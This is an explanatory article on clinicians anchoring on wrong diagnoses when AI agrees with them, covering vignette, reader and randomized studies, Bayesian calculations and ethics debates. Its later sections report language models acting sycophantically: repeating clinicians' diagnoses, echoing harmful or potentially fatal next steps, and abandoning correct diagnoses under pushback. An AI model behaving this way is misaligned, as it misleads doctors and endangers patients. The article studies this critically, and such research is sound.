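# When AI confirms a doctor's working diagnosis: what randomized and vignette studies show about anchoring on error

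## What does it mean for an AI to confirm a working diagnosis?

A working diagnosis is the diagnosis a clinician holds and acts on while the case is still open. Doctors have long tried these first ideas out on colleagues, and many now also try them on software, either a language model (a program such as ChatGPT that answers typed questions in prose) or a diagnostic AI built for a single task, such as telling melanoma from harmless moles in photographs. Sometimes the software supports a working diagnosis that is wrong. Most trials tested how clinicians respond to wrong AI advice in general, and few isolated advice that confirms a mistake the clinician had already made.

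In an invented case, a 76-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after three days of breathlessness and cough. She has a mild fever, the doctor hears crackles at the base of her right lung, and the X-ray shows a hazy patch there. He types these findings into an AI assistant, adds that he suspects pneumonia, and asks which antibiotic to start. The reply supports pneumonia, lists the findings that fit it, and proposes a drug. He orders the drug and a bag of intravenous fluid. But the woman has heart failure. Her heart pumps too weakly, fluid is backing up into her lungs, and the infusion adds to it. The doctor had seen her swollen ankles but left them out of his message, and he never asked how she was sleeping, so he didn't know she had slept propped up on pillows for a week.

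### Anchoring, confirmation bias and premature closure

The differential diagnosis is the ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, and the working diagnosis is normally the one at the top. This woman's list should have included pneumonia, heart failure, a blood clot in the lung and perhaps a few others. Ranking pneumonia first was reasonable, given her cough and fever. The problem was that the other conditions were no longer considered.

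Psychologists have several names for how that happens, and people easily confuse them because one bias tends to lead to the next. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first judgment or piece of information and adjusting too little afterwards. Here the anchor was probably the hazy patch. Confirmation bias affects how a person handles evidence once they have a hypothesis. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, a 2026 methods paper, describes it as searching selectively for supporting evidence and discounting evidence against the hypothesis. A doctor who asks about phlegm but never about pillows is searching selectively. Premature closure, as *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* defines it, means ending the search before the clinician has gathered or verified all the information.

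*Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study, found that anchoring was associated with both a later correct diagnosis and premature closure. The proposed explanation is that clinicians recover from a bad anchor by looking for evidence for and against it, and fail to recover if they stop looking or look only for evidence that fits.

An assistant's reply arrives in the middle of this process. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2020) draws on research into expert intuition to explain how people respond to new information. They first form a rough picture of the situation, which they keep if further data fit it. If the data clash with it, they switch to slower and more careful reasoning. A reply that supports pneumonia gives the doctor no reason to slow down, whereas "heart failure" would have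 clashed with the doctor's initial picture.

Human colleagues pose the same risk. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, summarise earlier work in which asking peers generally reduced bias, but a colleague who affirms a wrong hypothesis may raise the doctor's confidence in it. They also note that most diagnostic errors come from faulty approach and judgment, most commonly premature closure, and fewer from missing factual knowledge. The doctor in the example already knows that heart failure causes breathlessness, so an assistant that only supplies more facts about pneumonia does not help him.

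### Four combinations of right and wrong

Whether agreement does harm depends on whether the shared diagnosis is right. Jussupow and colleagues sorted the possible cases into a two-by-two table, with cells called Confirmation I and II and Disconfirmation I and II. Rosenbacke's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), gave the cells names that are easier to remember. In a false confirmation, the clinician is wrong and the AI agrees. In a false conflict, the clinician is right and the AI contradicts the diagnosis with a wrong one. In a true conflict, the clinician is wrong and the AI gives the right answer. In a true confirmation, both are right.

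The table below applies the names to the invented patient, who has heart failure. Its last column gives real frequencies from a study in which 109 clinicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and later with an AI that was right about 80% of the time. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) published the counts in their *Reply to* a comment by Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler.

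| Combination | Doctor | Assistant | What the doctor should do | Readings in the data of Wies and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True confirmation | heart failure | heart failure | keep the diagnosis | 853 |
| True conflict | pneumonia | heart failure | change it | 359 |
| False conflict | heart failure | pneumonia | keep it and reject the advice | 146 |
| False confirmation | pneumonia | pneumonia | change it, with no prompt from the AI | 150 |

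Rosenbacke mostly uses the names for errors that clinicians make after seeing the advice. In what he calls a true conflict error, a clinician who is wrong rejects correct advice. In a false conflict error, a clinician who is right switches to the AI's wrong answer, which is a form of automation bias (accepting a machine's output without checking it enough). Wies and colleagues objected that errors alone give an incomplete picture. In each combination the clinician can keep the first diagnosis or change it, which makes eight cases, four of which end well. Rosenbacke's three errors leave out one of the bad cases, in which the clinician and the AI are both right but the clinician switches to a wrong answer. This happened 58 times. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a 2026 study of lung cancer care, uses the eight-case version.

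Suppose a doctor wrongly suspects pneumonia and sticks with that diagnosis after the assistant agrees. Rosenbacke counts this as a false confirmation error, even though the doctor was wrong before consulting the assistant and might well have stayed wrong without it. In Rosenbacke's study of eleven physicians, such errors made up two-thirds of the total, with an AI that he had deliberately set to be wrong 40% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how many errors the AI caused, because it includes any that the doctors would have made without it.

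The two-by-two table also simplifies medicine, as Rosenbacke concedes. Doctors are often unsure, the true diagnosis can stay uncertain even after death, and patients can have more than one disease. Pneumonia can trigger heart failure in someone with a weak heart, so the woman could have had both, and the assistant would then have been half right. The table also leaves out cases where the doctor and the assistant are both wrong but disagree, such as when the doctor thinks pneumonia, the assistant suggests a blood clot and the patient has heart failure. That cannot happen when the only options are melanoma and a harmless mole, but it can happen often in general medicine.

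An AI can agree with a working diagnosis to different degrees. A reply that ranks pneumonia first and heart failure a close second, and suggests a blood test to separate them, does much less to end the search for other diagnoses than a reply that goes straight to the antibiotic dose. Some tasks don't have a yes-or-no answer to agree on. The pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image, and an AI's estimate can be anywhere from very near to very far from the clinician's.

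The table, though crude, helps clarify a dispute in medical ethics. Kempt and Nagel proposed that a doctor who uses AI for a second opinion should bring in another human only when the AI's conclusion differs substantially from the doctor's own. Jongsma and Sand replied that agreement needs as much backing as disagreement and wanted a second human opinion either way. In *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) argue that the dispute depends on how common false confirmation is and how much damage it does. That seems right, because Kempt and Nagel's rule calls for another human in substantial conflicts, true or false, but never in a false confirmation.

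### Two routes to the same wrong answer

An AI can arrive at the doctor's mistake on its own, or it can take the mistake from the doctor.

An image classifier can only match a doctor's working diagnosis without knowing it, because it receives a photograph or an X-ray and nothing about what the doctor thinks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, a study of skin images, dermatologists working without AI support and the classifier were both wrong in 8% of cases. A doctor and a classifier can make the same mistake because the same image misleads both. A classifier may also have learned doctors' mistakes from images they labelled.

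In the study by Wies and colleagues, the clinicians and the AI were wrong on the same readings more often than chance would predict. The clinicians were wrong in 509 of the 1,508 readings and the AI in 296. If their errors had been statistically independent, both would have been wrong in about 100 readings, but both were wrong in 150, presumably because some lesions are hard for clinicians and AI alike. Wies and colleagues call the correctness of the two independent, which is accurate in the sense that the clinicians gave their first diagnosis without the AI's advice.

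A language model can also err independently, but the doctor's opinion can influence its answer too, because whatever the doctor types, including "I think this is pneumonia", is part of its input. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what its user says or seems to want, whether or not that is correct. Content steering is a narrower, measurable effect in which a clinician's stated diagnoses or plans enter the model's answer beyond what it would have produced alone. Researchers can look for it by giving the model the same case with and without the doctor's opinion and comparing the answers.

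That comparison would miss part of what went wrong in the example. The doctor left the swollen ankles out of his message, so his description fit pneumonia better than the patient did. Even a model with no tendency to please would have favored pneumonia. Anchoring had already shaped his summary, and deleting the sentence with his opinion would not restore the missing finding.

A model may lean towards its user's view partly because of how developers train it. Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers commonly have people compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind of answer people pick. These people cannot always check the medicine. If they favour answers that match their own opinions, even slightly and without noticing, training will reinforce agreement whether or not it is correct. The strength of this tendency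 should vary between models, since developers use different methods and some train against it. University of Arizona researchers found differences when they tested seven models in long conversations. Kelley said in a university news report that GPT-3.5 was the most prone to reaffirm misinformation. Those conversations were not clinical and newer models have since replaced all seven, so this is weak evidence about the assistants doctors use today.

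### What each kind of study can show

A vignette is a written case, often based on a real patient, that study participants diagnose. The researchers know the answer and control every word, so they can change one thing, such as whether the AI's advice is right, and keep the rest the same. They can also plant an error in the advice to see who catches it. Vignettes therefore show a good deal about how clinicians weigh information they already have, but much less about how they look for it. *Immersive high fidelity simulation* argues for using simulated patients because confirmation bias is more likely when information arrives piece by piece, as it does at the bedside, whereas a case on paper or on a screen presents it all at once. Vignette studies may therefore understate the problem.

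In reader studies, clinicians interpret a set of images, such as X-rays, skin photographs or tissue slides, often once without the AI and once with it, so that each person's two readings can be compared. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts judge 20 image patches alone and then, after a two-week break meant to let memory fade, judge them again with an AI's estimate on display. The main advantage of recording a first diagnosis is that researchers can tell a false confirmation from a case where the AI introduced the wrong diagnosis. But when the AI round always comes last, they can't separate the effect of the advice from the effects of practice and of taking a second look.

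Randomization removes that confusion. If a trial randomly assigns doctors to work with or without an assistant, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, and a difference in accuracy beyond what chance would produce can count as the assistant's effect. Researchers can also randomize within vignette and reader studies, for example by randomly choosing which cases come with wrong advice. But they can't randomly assign which doctors start out wrong. They can encourage an error, say with a misleading referral note, but some doctors will resist it, and those who are misled will differ from those who aren't.

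This is why we learn less about false confirmation from trials of wrong advice than one might expect. The usual result is a single average that pools clinicians whom the AI contradicted with clinicians whom it confirmed. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study on chest X-rays, is an example. The researchers altered the AI's results so that it flagged eight normal cases as abnormal. Radiologists misjudged these cases 51.4% of the time without AI and between 80.5% and 86.0% of the time with the wrong result, depending on the condition. With only eight cases the margins of error are wide, but the direction is clear, and the rise must come mostly from readings that would otherwise have been right. The error rate can show almost nothing about the AI's effect on the other half of the readings, which would have been wrong anyway. The AI's agreement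 may have made those radiologists more confident or kept them from looking again, but their readings would count as wrong either way.

To isolate the effect of AI confirmation, a study must record each clinician's first diagnosis, identify the clinicians who got it wrong, and randomly assign them to receive advice that agrees, advice that contradicts, or no advice. The group without advice is important because people often keep a first diagnosis even when nobody confirms it. In 2020, Jussupow and colleagues criticized most earlier work for assuming that the system's advice was correct. In 2024, Rosbach and colleagues wrote that few studies had measured confirmation bias in medical experts working with AI, and they knew of none in pathology before their own.

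## How much should a doctor's confidence rise when the AI agrees?

Until someone runs that experiment, doctors have to decide for themselves how much weight to give an AI assistant's agreement. Medical ethicists have argued about this since 2022, and some of their disagreement depends on probabilities that are easy to calculate.

### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, start from second opinions between human doctors. Patients ask for them when they doubt a diagnosis, doctors when they are unsure, and some health systems require them, as Germany does in breast cancer screening. The two physicians are roughly equals looking at the same evidence, so a colleague's agreement should make the doctor more confident and a colleague's disagreement less confident. If they disagree, they can discuss the case, and one may point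 to a blood result the other overlooked, or they may order another test.

They argue that a doctor cannot do this with a diagnostic AI, because it responds to data and not to reasons. In their view, tools that explain an AI's output don't solve the problem, since the doctor has to read the reasons into the explanation. So a doctor whom the AI contradicts must either adopt a diagnosis she can't justify or reject one she can't refute. They compare her to a doctor who consults a colleague with an excellent record. The colleague gives a different diagnosis but dies before explaining it. They say we would not let the doctor simply adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it.

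Their rule of disagreement avoids the problem by having the AI give the second opinion and calling in another physician only if that opinion "contradicts the initial diagnosis of the physician-in-charge". If the AI agrees with enough confidence, the doctor may go ahead. The rule is a little vague about what counts as a contradiction. Elsewhere in the paper, another physician is called in when the AI's opinion differs too much from the doctor's, which leaves unclear what to do when the AI lists the same three conditions in a different order.

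The best argument for the rule is that it directs limited human time to the cases where a mistake is most likely. It also keeps responsibility with people, because no one has to justify a decision by citing the AI. When the AI agrees, the doctor acts on a diagnosis she reached herself and can defend. When it disagrees, a second person who can give reasons joins the decision.

### Whether agreement needs a defence too

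In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) argue that a doctor who wants to avoid naive confirmation has to justify treating an AI's agreement as confirmation at all. Two physicians can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and neither knows whether the other has confirmed anything until they compare reasons. A doctor can't compare reasons with an opaque AI. Jongsma and Sand allow that opacity matters less in simple visual tasks such as classifying skin lesions.

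Jongsma and Sand's reply is closer to a reductio (an argument that a position leads to a conclusion its holders won't want to accept). Some readers, including Rosenbacke and colleagues, take it as a call for a second human opinion in every case. If disagreement with an AI requires another physician, and agreement carries the same burden, then agreement requires another physician too. The AI would then make diagnosis slower, which Jongsma and Sand see as a considerable reason to reject the rule. They would rather make AI easier to interpret and train doctors to watch for declining accuracy and poor data.

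Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small lung clot and a history of gut bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Under the rule of disagreement, the doctor would call a colleague, but treatment for a lung clot has to start promptly, and the colleague might propose yet another treatment. The doctor could instead move partway toward the AI's recommendation and choose a short course of blood thinners. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma conclude that no standard protocol can cover every disagreement.

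They are blunter about agreement, objecting that the rule uses the AI as a "confirmation machine" although the doctor and the AI may both be wrong. They say that when no one knows in advance which of the two is right, it is unwarranted to require a justification for disagreement but not for agreement.

That objection goes too far, because a doctor can know that one situation is riskier than the other without knowing who is right.

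### What agreement is worth

Suppose a doctor's working diagnosis is right 70% of the time and an AI's is right 85% of the time. These figures, like the others below, are illustrative and don't come from any study. Assume the AI is equally likely to be right whether or not the doctor is, and that when both are wrong, they name the same wrong disease 30% of the time.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, the doctor is right about 7,000, and the AI agrees on 5,950 of those. The doctor is wrong about the other 3,000. The AI is also wrong about 450 of these, and in 135 cases it gives the same wrong answer as the doctor. The two therefore agree on 6,085 patients, and the doctor is right about 5,950 of them, or roughly 98%.

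The jump from 70% to 98% is large because the AI would rarely agree with a mistake. It agrees 85% of the time when the doctor is right and 4.5% of the time when the doctor is wrong, so agreement is about 19 times as likely when the doctor is right. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the doctor multiplies the odds of being right by 19, so odds of 7 to 3 become about 44 to 1.

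The doctor and the AI disagree about 3,915 patients, and the doctor is right about only 1,050 of them (27%). The AI is right about 2,550, and neither is right about the remaining 315. On these assumptions, Kempt and Nagel are justified in treating agreement and disagreement differently. Their rule would send 39% of patients to another physician, including 2,865 of the 3,000 whom the doctor had misdiagnosed.

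But the result depends heavily on the AI answering independently of the doctor. If the AI is a language model that copies the doctor's diagnosis in half of cases and answers independently in the rest, it agrees in all of the first half and in 60.85% of the second, or 80.4% overall. The doctor is right and the model agrees in 64.75% of all cases (half of 70% plus half of 59.5%). So when they agree, the doctor is right about 81% of the time (0.6475 / 0.804). If the model always copies, its agreement carries no information and the figure stays at 70%.

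| Cases in which the model copies the doctor | How often they agree | Chance the doctor is right when they agree | Share of the doctor's mistakes that the AI contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61% | 98% | 96% |
| 10% | 65% | 93% | 86% |
| 25% | 71% | 88% | 72% |
| 50% | 80% | 81% | 48% |
| all | 100% | 70% | 0% |

If the AI copies the doctor's diagnosis just 10% of the time, the share of agreements that are wrong roughly triples, from 2.2% to 6.5%. Finding out how often a given model does this would require testing it with the kind of message doctors actually write.

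Copying would also make the disagreement rule look better than it is. With half the answers copied, the share of patients sent to another physician falls from 39% to 20%. A hospital that tracked only this number might conclude that its doctors and AI were improving, when the rule now missed more than half of the doctors' mistakes.

Disagreement keeps its value even if the assistant sometimes copies the doctor's diagnosis, because every disagreement comes from a case it answered independently. The doctor is still right in only 27% of those disagreements. A doctor who suspects an assistant of flattery should discount its agreement heavily but still take its objections seriously.

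### When independence fails

A one-sided summary can have the same effect even if the model isn't sycophantic, as in the invented pneumonia case, and a mistaken doctor is more likely to write one. Suppose a misleading summary leads the AI to the doctor's answer in half of the cases where the doctor is wrong, and the AI is otherwise independent. When the two agree, the doctor is then right 79% of the time, slightly less than the 81% in the copying example.

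Agreement is also weaker evidence when the same cases are hard for both doctor and AI. In the melanoma readings of Wies and colleagues, clinicians were right 66% of the time on their own and 85% of the time (853 of 1,003) when the AI agreed with them. If the clinicians' and the AI's errors had been independent, the second figure would have been 89%. The loss is fairly small, but the AI was an image classifier, which doesn't see the clinician's opinion and so can't copy it.

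The figures of 70% and 85% are averages over a whole caseload, but doctors tend to ask for help with the harder cases. If the doctor is right 40% of the time on a particular kind of case and the AI 50%, agreement should raise the doctor's confidence to only 69%, even if the two judgments are fully independent.

An AI's accuracy on test data may also not carry over to the clinic. Rosenbacke points out in his thesis that accuracy depends on how common the disease is, and that developers often train and test on data where the disease is much more common than among ordinary patients. When a disease is rare, false alarms can outnumber true positives even for a fairly specific test. An AI that agrees with a doctor's suspicion of a rare disease may therefore add much less evidence than its advertised accuracy suggests.

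A doctor is justified in treating the AI's agreement as confirmation if she has good reason to think its answer would probably have been different had she been wrong. She may not need the AI's reasons to judge this, although Jongsma and Sand think she does. She could learn most of what she needs from a record of how the AI answered when other doctors were mistaken, though she could still wonder whether her patient resembles the ones in the record.

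Kempt and Nagel came close to stating the independence condition. They assume that the AI forms its own diagnosis from the same evidence, and they say that a physician who asks for a second opinion should share all her information, not withhold some to get the answer she wants. They also warn that if doctors could change the machine's settings, they would keep changing them until its results looked sensible. With a chat assistant, a doctor can do this without technical skill by rephrasing the question.

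In their blog post *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel worried that the AI might go first and the doctor might then work backwards to a diagnosis that fits. One remedy they suggested was a "merely reactive" system. That seems sensible for an image classifier. But a language model that only reacts may have the doctor's diagnosis in its input when it answers, so the remedy for one kind of false agreement could produce another.

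### Rosenbacke's simulation

The calculation above shows how often agreement misleads. Rosenbacke and colleagues instead estimated the share of all decisions that end in false confirmation. They called their method a simulation, but they only multiplied the AI's error rate by the physician's, at a range of accuracies.

The estimates depend mostly on two assumptions. One is that the physician and the AI err independently, because an ideal second opinion is blind to the first. The other is that physicians never catch a false confirmation, which comes from Rosenbacke's small study of ear infections. If physician and AI are each right half the time, both are wrong in 25% of cases. That falls to 4% if each is 80% accurate and 1% if each is 90% accurate. The paper acknowledges that when both are highly accurate, or when the AI alone is right more than 95% of the time, the rule of disagreement keeps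 false confirmations below about 3%.

In the body of the paper, 5% to 30% is the share of all joint decisions that are false confirmations. The abstract describes this as "decreasing diagnostic accuracy to between 5% and 30%", which read literally means that doctors working with AI would be right in only 5% to 30% of cases. "Decreasing" is also misleading, because here too the physician was wrong before the AI agreed. The physician loses a chance to correct the mistake, and possibly some willingness to keep looking.

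The top of the range, 30%, is also hard to justify. The two error rates multiply to 30% if, for example, one party is right only 40% of the time and the other 50%. The reviews that Rosenbacke and his co-authors cite report accuracy of 55% to 99% for AI and 53% to 99% for physicians. Even at the bottom of both ranges, the product of the error rates is about 21%.

The method overstates false confirmation in one way and understates it in another. It overstates it by counting every case in which the doctor and the AI are both wrong, even when they name different diseases and the rule would send the patient to another physician. If the doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 85%, both are wrong in 4.5% of cases but make the same mistake in only 1.35%.

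Errors that are not independent have the opposite effect. If the model copies half the time, that 1.35% becomes almost 16%. Even without copying, the errors in the melanoma readings were not fully independent, so when Rosenbacke and two co-authors applied the same multiplication to that study, their estimate of 6.6% of readings was about a third too low.

The simulation's figures are shares of all decisions, but a doctor reading a reply that agrees with her wants to know how often such replies are wrong. On a yes-or-no question where the doctor and the AI are each right 60% of the time, false confirmations are 16% of all decisions but 31% of agreements.

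Rosenbacke and colleagues reject both earlier positions, calling the rule of disagreement clinically hazardous and a second human opinion in every case impractical. Whether or not the AI agrees, they want physicians to consider asking a colleague, depending on how uncertain the diagnosis is, how much is at stake and what the patient wants. This is reasonable but gives little guidance on how many agreements deserve another look. In the illustrative numbers, a second physician working with an independent AI would have to review about 45 agreed cases to find one shared mistake, which few hospitals could afford outside high-stakes diagnoses. With a model that copies the doctor half the time, it would take about five, and it would probably be cheaper to stop telling the model what the doctor thinks.

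## Do language models echo the diagnosis a clinician gives them?

Hiding a doctor's opinion from a model is worthwhile only if models often copy that opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how often they do. The models responded to prepared text and no clinicians made decisions, so the results show how often a model would repeat a doctor's ideas back to her, but not whether she would act on them.

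### One case, three versions

The cases came from the Case Records of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a series in which specialists work through a difficult case. Lopez and colleagues took 78 records published between January 2024 and January 2026 and dropped 17, mostly because the opening description didn't contain enough information to reach the diagnosis. They removed the specialists' reasoning and everything after it from the other 61. A medical student then listed the diagnoses the specialists had considered and the tests that led to the answer, and an experienced clinician checked the lists.

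One patient had pernicious anemia, in which the body can't absorb vitamin B12. The expert version of the clinician's input listed six possibilities, including pernicious anemia, and recommended measuring B12. The misleading version gave the same list without pernicious anemia and, instead of the useful tests, recommended high-dose steroids, broad-spectrum antibiotics, a full-body CT scan and sending the patient home with iron tablets.

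Lopez and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen. They ran these in 21 variants because several models let the user set the amount of inference-time reasoning (the working a model writes out before it answers). Each model received three versions of each case (alone, with the expert input and with the misleading input), 20 times per version. The models were instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

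The misleading input resembles input from a doctor who hasn't thought of the right answer. The doctor in the pneumonia example had instead committed to one wrong disease and asked which drug to give. Lopez and colleagues tested that kind of commitment separately, in a set of arguments between clinician and model.

### How much of the clinician's list came back

Some overlap is expected even if the clinician's list doesn't influence the model, so Lopez and colleagues compared how much each model's answers overlapped with the list before and after the model saw it. A separate model, GPT-5.1, matched the items, accepting synonyms and broader categories. Its judgments agreed closely with a clinician's on samples of 200 to 500 items.

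The share of replies that had at least three diagnoses in common with the expert list rose from 65.8% without any clinician input to 93.5% with the expert input. For recommended next steps, the share with at least three in common rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The size of the shift depended heavily on the model. The average proportion of the clinician's diagnoses that reappeared rose by 10.6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro on its low reasoning setting and by 48.5 for the version of Qwen3 that doesn't reason before answering.

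A doctor would also find it hard to recognise her own diagnoses in the model's reply. The instructions asked the model for its own analysis first, then for a synthesis of the two opinions, with each item labelled by origin. Lopez and colleagues scored diagnoses using only the part presented as independent. They argue that this presentation makes content steering harder to detect than ordinary sycophancy, where the doctor can at least see that the model is agreeing with her. The scoring of next steps was looser because the judge read the whole reply, so some of the repeated steps may have appeared only in the joint plan, openly marked as the clinician's.

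### What expert and misleading input did to accuracy

The table shows how often the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in the model's list, for six of the 21 variants.

| Model | Case alone | After expert input | After misleading input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
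| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended reasoning | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

Expert input improved every variant, by 20.4 points on average. But the expert list always contained the right answer, so a model could score 100% by copying the whole list. The non-reasoning Qwen3 came close to doing this. After expert input, it repeated the clinician's diagnoses 48.5 points more often overall and the correct one 44.2 points more often, about what one would expect if it copied items whether or not they were right.

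The correct diagnosis ranked first more often in all 21 variants. This looks like better evidence of reasoning, since a model that merely copied the list would have no obvious reason to put the right item first. But the expert's recommended tests, which were the ones that had led to the answer, could have given it away. In the anemia case, they included a B12 test and a work-up for the stomach disease that causes B12 deficiency, so a model could have guessed the favoured diagnosis from the tests without weighing the patient's findings. Lopez and colleagues accept that they can't separate better reasoning from copying, and say the same would be true of any study that shows the model a list containing the answer.

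Misleading input lowered inclusion of the correct diagnosis by 5.4 points on average, and the loss was statistically significant in 14 variants. The loss ranged from zero for Gemini 3 Pro on high reasoning to 29.8 points for GPT-4o. The average loss is much smaller than the average gain, which makes sense because a model that found the correct diagnosis on its own can still include it. The misleading list only adds other candidates that take up space in a reply limited to three to seven diagnoses, and it contains no argument against the correct one.

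The average may also be too optimistic, because the models could have seen some of these published cases in training. Lopez and colleagues compared cases published before and after each model's knowledge cutoff and reported that no model did significantly better on the older ones. But their supplementary figures mark a significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 after misleading input, when it listed the right diagnosis in 75.8% of runs on older cases and 58.5% on newer ones. Given the case alone, it did so in 74.8% and 66.0% of runs. The misleading input therefore lowered this model's score by 7.5 points on the newer cases, which it couldn't have seen in training, but didn't lower it on the older ones.

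The loss was larger on newer cases in all 12 Anthropic and Google variants. Gemini 3 Pro on high reasoning lost about two points on newer cases, but its average hid this because it gained two points on older ones. GPT-5 showed no consistent pattern. The Anthropic and Google models had only 20 to 30 newer cases, and those may have been easier to get wrong. But if memory of the older cases explains the difference, a doctor with a new patient should expect more steering than the average across all cases.

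### Mistakes that real doctors made

A medical student wrote the misleading inputs, and real mistakes may look different. Lopez and colleagues therefore also gave GPT-4o 92 assessments exactly as 28 clinicians had entered them for six cases in an earlier randomized trial by Everett and colleagues. In 25 of the 92, the clinician had missed the correct diagnosis and left out steps needed to reach it.

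When GPT-4o saw only the cases, it listed the right diagnosis in 482 of the 500 runs (96%) that corresponded to these 25 assessments. After reading the mistaken assessments, it did so in 306 (61%). This is the study's closest test of false confirmation, although GPT-4o could leave out the right diagnosis without endorsing the doctor's favoured one. The drop can be loosely read as a copying rate of a little over a third. For copying rates in that range, the earlier illustrative calculation put the chance that the doctor is right when the AI agrees at between 81% and 88%.

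Most of the loss came from one case. For the sixth patient, whose diagnosis nine clinicians had missed, GPT-4o's inclusion rate fell from 90% to 2%. For the second patient, whose diagnosis eight clinicians had missed, GPT-4o still listed the correct diagnosis every time. For the fourth patient, the rate fell from 100% to 77.5%. Evidently only some errors sway a model, and six cases are too few to learn which.

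GPT-4o also absorbed clinicians' ideas when their input was not misleading, even on cases it could solve without them. Among the 67 assessments outside the misleading group, GPT-4o was already right every time in five of the six cases, so the clinicians' reasoning had almost nothing to add. Yet the share of its replies with at least three diagnoses in common with the clinicians' lists rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

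### Harmful next steps

A wrong diagnosis harms patients through the steps that follow it. The misleading inputs to the journal cases contained 259 next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest. Clinicians graded how much harm each step could do on a World Health Organization scale and judged 13 harmless, leaving 246. When two clinicians graded the same 114 steps, they agreed on 78%. Where they differed, Lopez and colleagues kept the more severe grade.

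The next table shows the percentage of these steps that each model repeated in at least one of its 20 runs.

| Model | Mild harm (59 steps) | Moderate (99) | Severe (61) | Death (27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 88% | 90% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 91% | 82% | 78% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59% | 48% | 38% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39% | 34% | 31% | 11% |

In 14 of the 21 variants, the model repeated more dangerous steps less often. GPT-4o showed little of this pattern and repeated 21 of the 27 steps that could have killed the patient.

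These percentages are higher than a doctor who asks once would see, because a step counts even if it appeared in only one of 20 runs. They also include steps the model might have proposed without the clinician's input, since broad-spectrum antibiotics are a common suggestion for a very sick patient. The models differ more sharply once the model-alone baseline is subtracted. GPT-4o's overlap with the harmful steps rose by 34.2 points after it saw them, whereas Gemini 3 Pro's rose by about half a point at most. Most of the harmful steps in Gemini's row are therefore probably ones it would have suggested anyway rather than echoes of the clinician, though they are still a problem.

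### When the doctor argues

Doctors don't always accept the first reply, so Lopez and colleagues also staged disagreements. In runs where the model's list contained the correct diagnosis, they asked the model to choose one diagnosis from the list. A simulated clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a wrong one if it had chosen correctly. When arguing for a wrong diagnosis, the clinician usually cited five findings from the case that seemed to support it.

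GPT-4o accepted 100% of arguments for the right diagnosis and 97% of arguments for the wrong one. Llama 3.3's results were almost identical. The reasoning version of Qwen3 moved to the right diagnosis in only 11.9% of cases and to the wrong one in 6.6%. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted 86% of correct arguments and 46% of wrong ones, compared with 26% and 6% on high reasoning.

In the earlier illustrative group of 10,000 patients, the doctor and the independent AI disagreed in about 3,600 cases where one of them was right (the doctor in 1,050, the AI in 2,550). If every doctor argued her case, a model that yielded as GPT-4o did would concede nearly all of these disagreements. The doctor would be right in 30% of the concessions, compared with 29% of the disagreements before anyone argued. In the same situation, a model that yielded as GPT-5 did on high reasoning would concede about 430 times,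 and the doctor would be right in roughly 64% of those concessions. Its concession would therefore be evidence that the doctor was right, but the model would also keep its own wrong answer in three-quarters of the disagreements where the doctor was right.

A well-chosen wrong diagnosis was more persuasive than a poor one in 20 of the 21 variants. GPT-5 without reasoning was misled 46% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% of the time when the clinician gave none. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned the right diagnosis less often when the clinician gave reasons (43%) than when the clinician gave none (74%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may treat a bare statement as an authoritative judgment and examine an argument more critically, but they didn't test this.

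Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, found a similar weakness in Sonnet 4.5 with a different method. They gave ten models 897 diagnostic cases and followed each answer with four rounds of pushback, from mild confusion to open scepticism about AI. Sonnet 4.5 kept its diagnosis in 44% of cases after the first and gentlest round, and in 16% after the fourth. GPT-5 kept its diagnosis through all four rounds in 83% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 81% and GPT-4o in 39%.

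Kim and colleagues also report that models abandon correct answers more readily than wrong ones, which would be alarming if it applied to diagnosis. They measured this on a separate set of 1,000 yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research, where GPT-5 gave up 88% of its correct answers and 68% of its incorrect ones. But the models also tended to choose "maybe" and stick to it. If "maybe" was often wrong, that habit could produce much of the gap. Lopez and colleagues found that most models moved more easily towards the right diagnosis than away from it, though the clinician in their study gave good arguments when the diagnosis they suggested was right.

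### Wrong hints from patients, and the newest models

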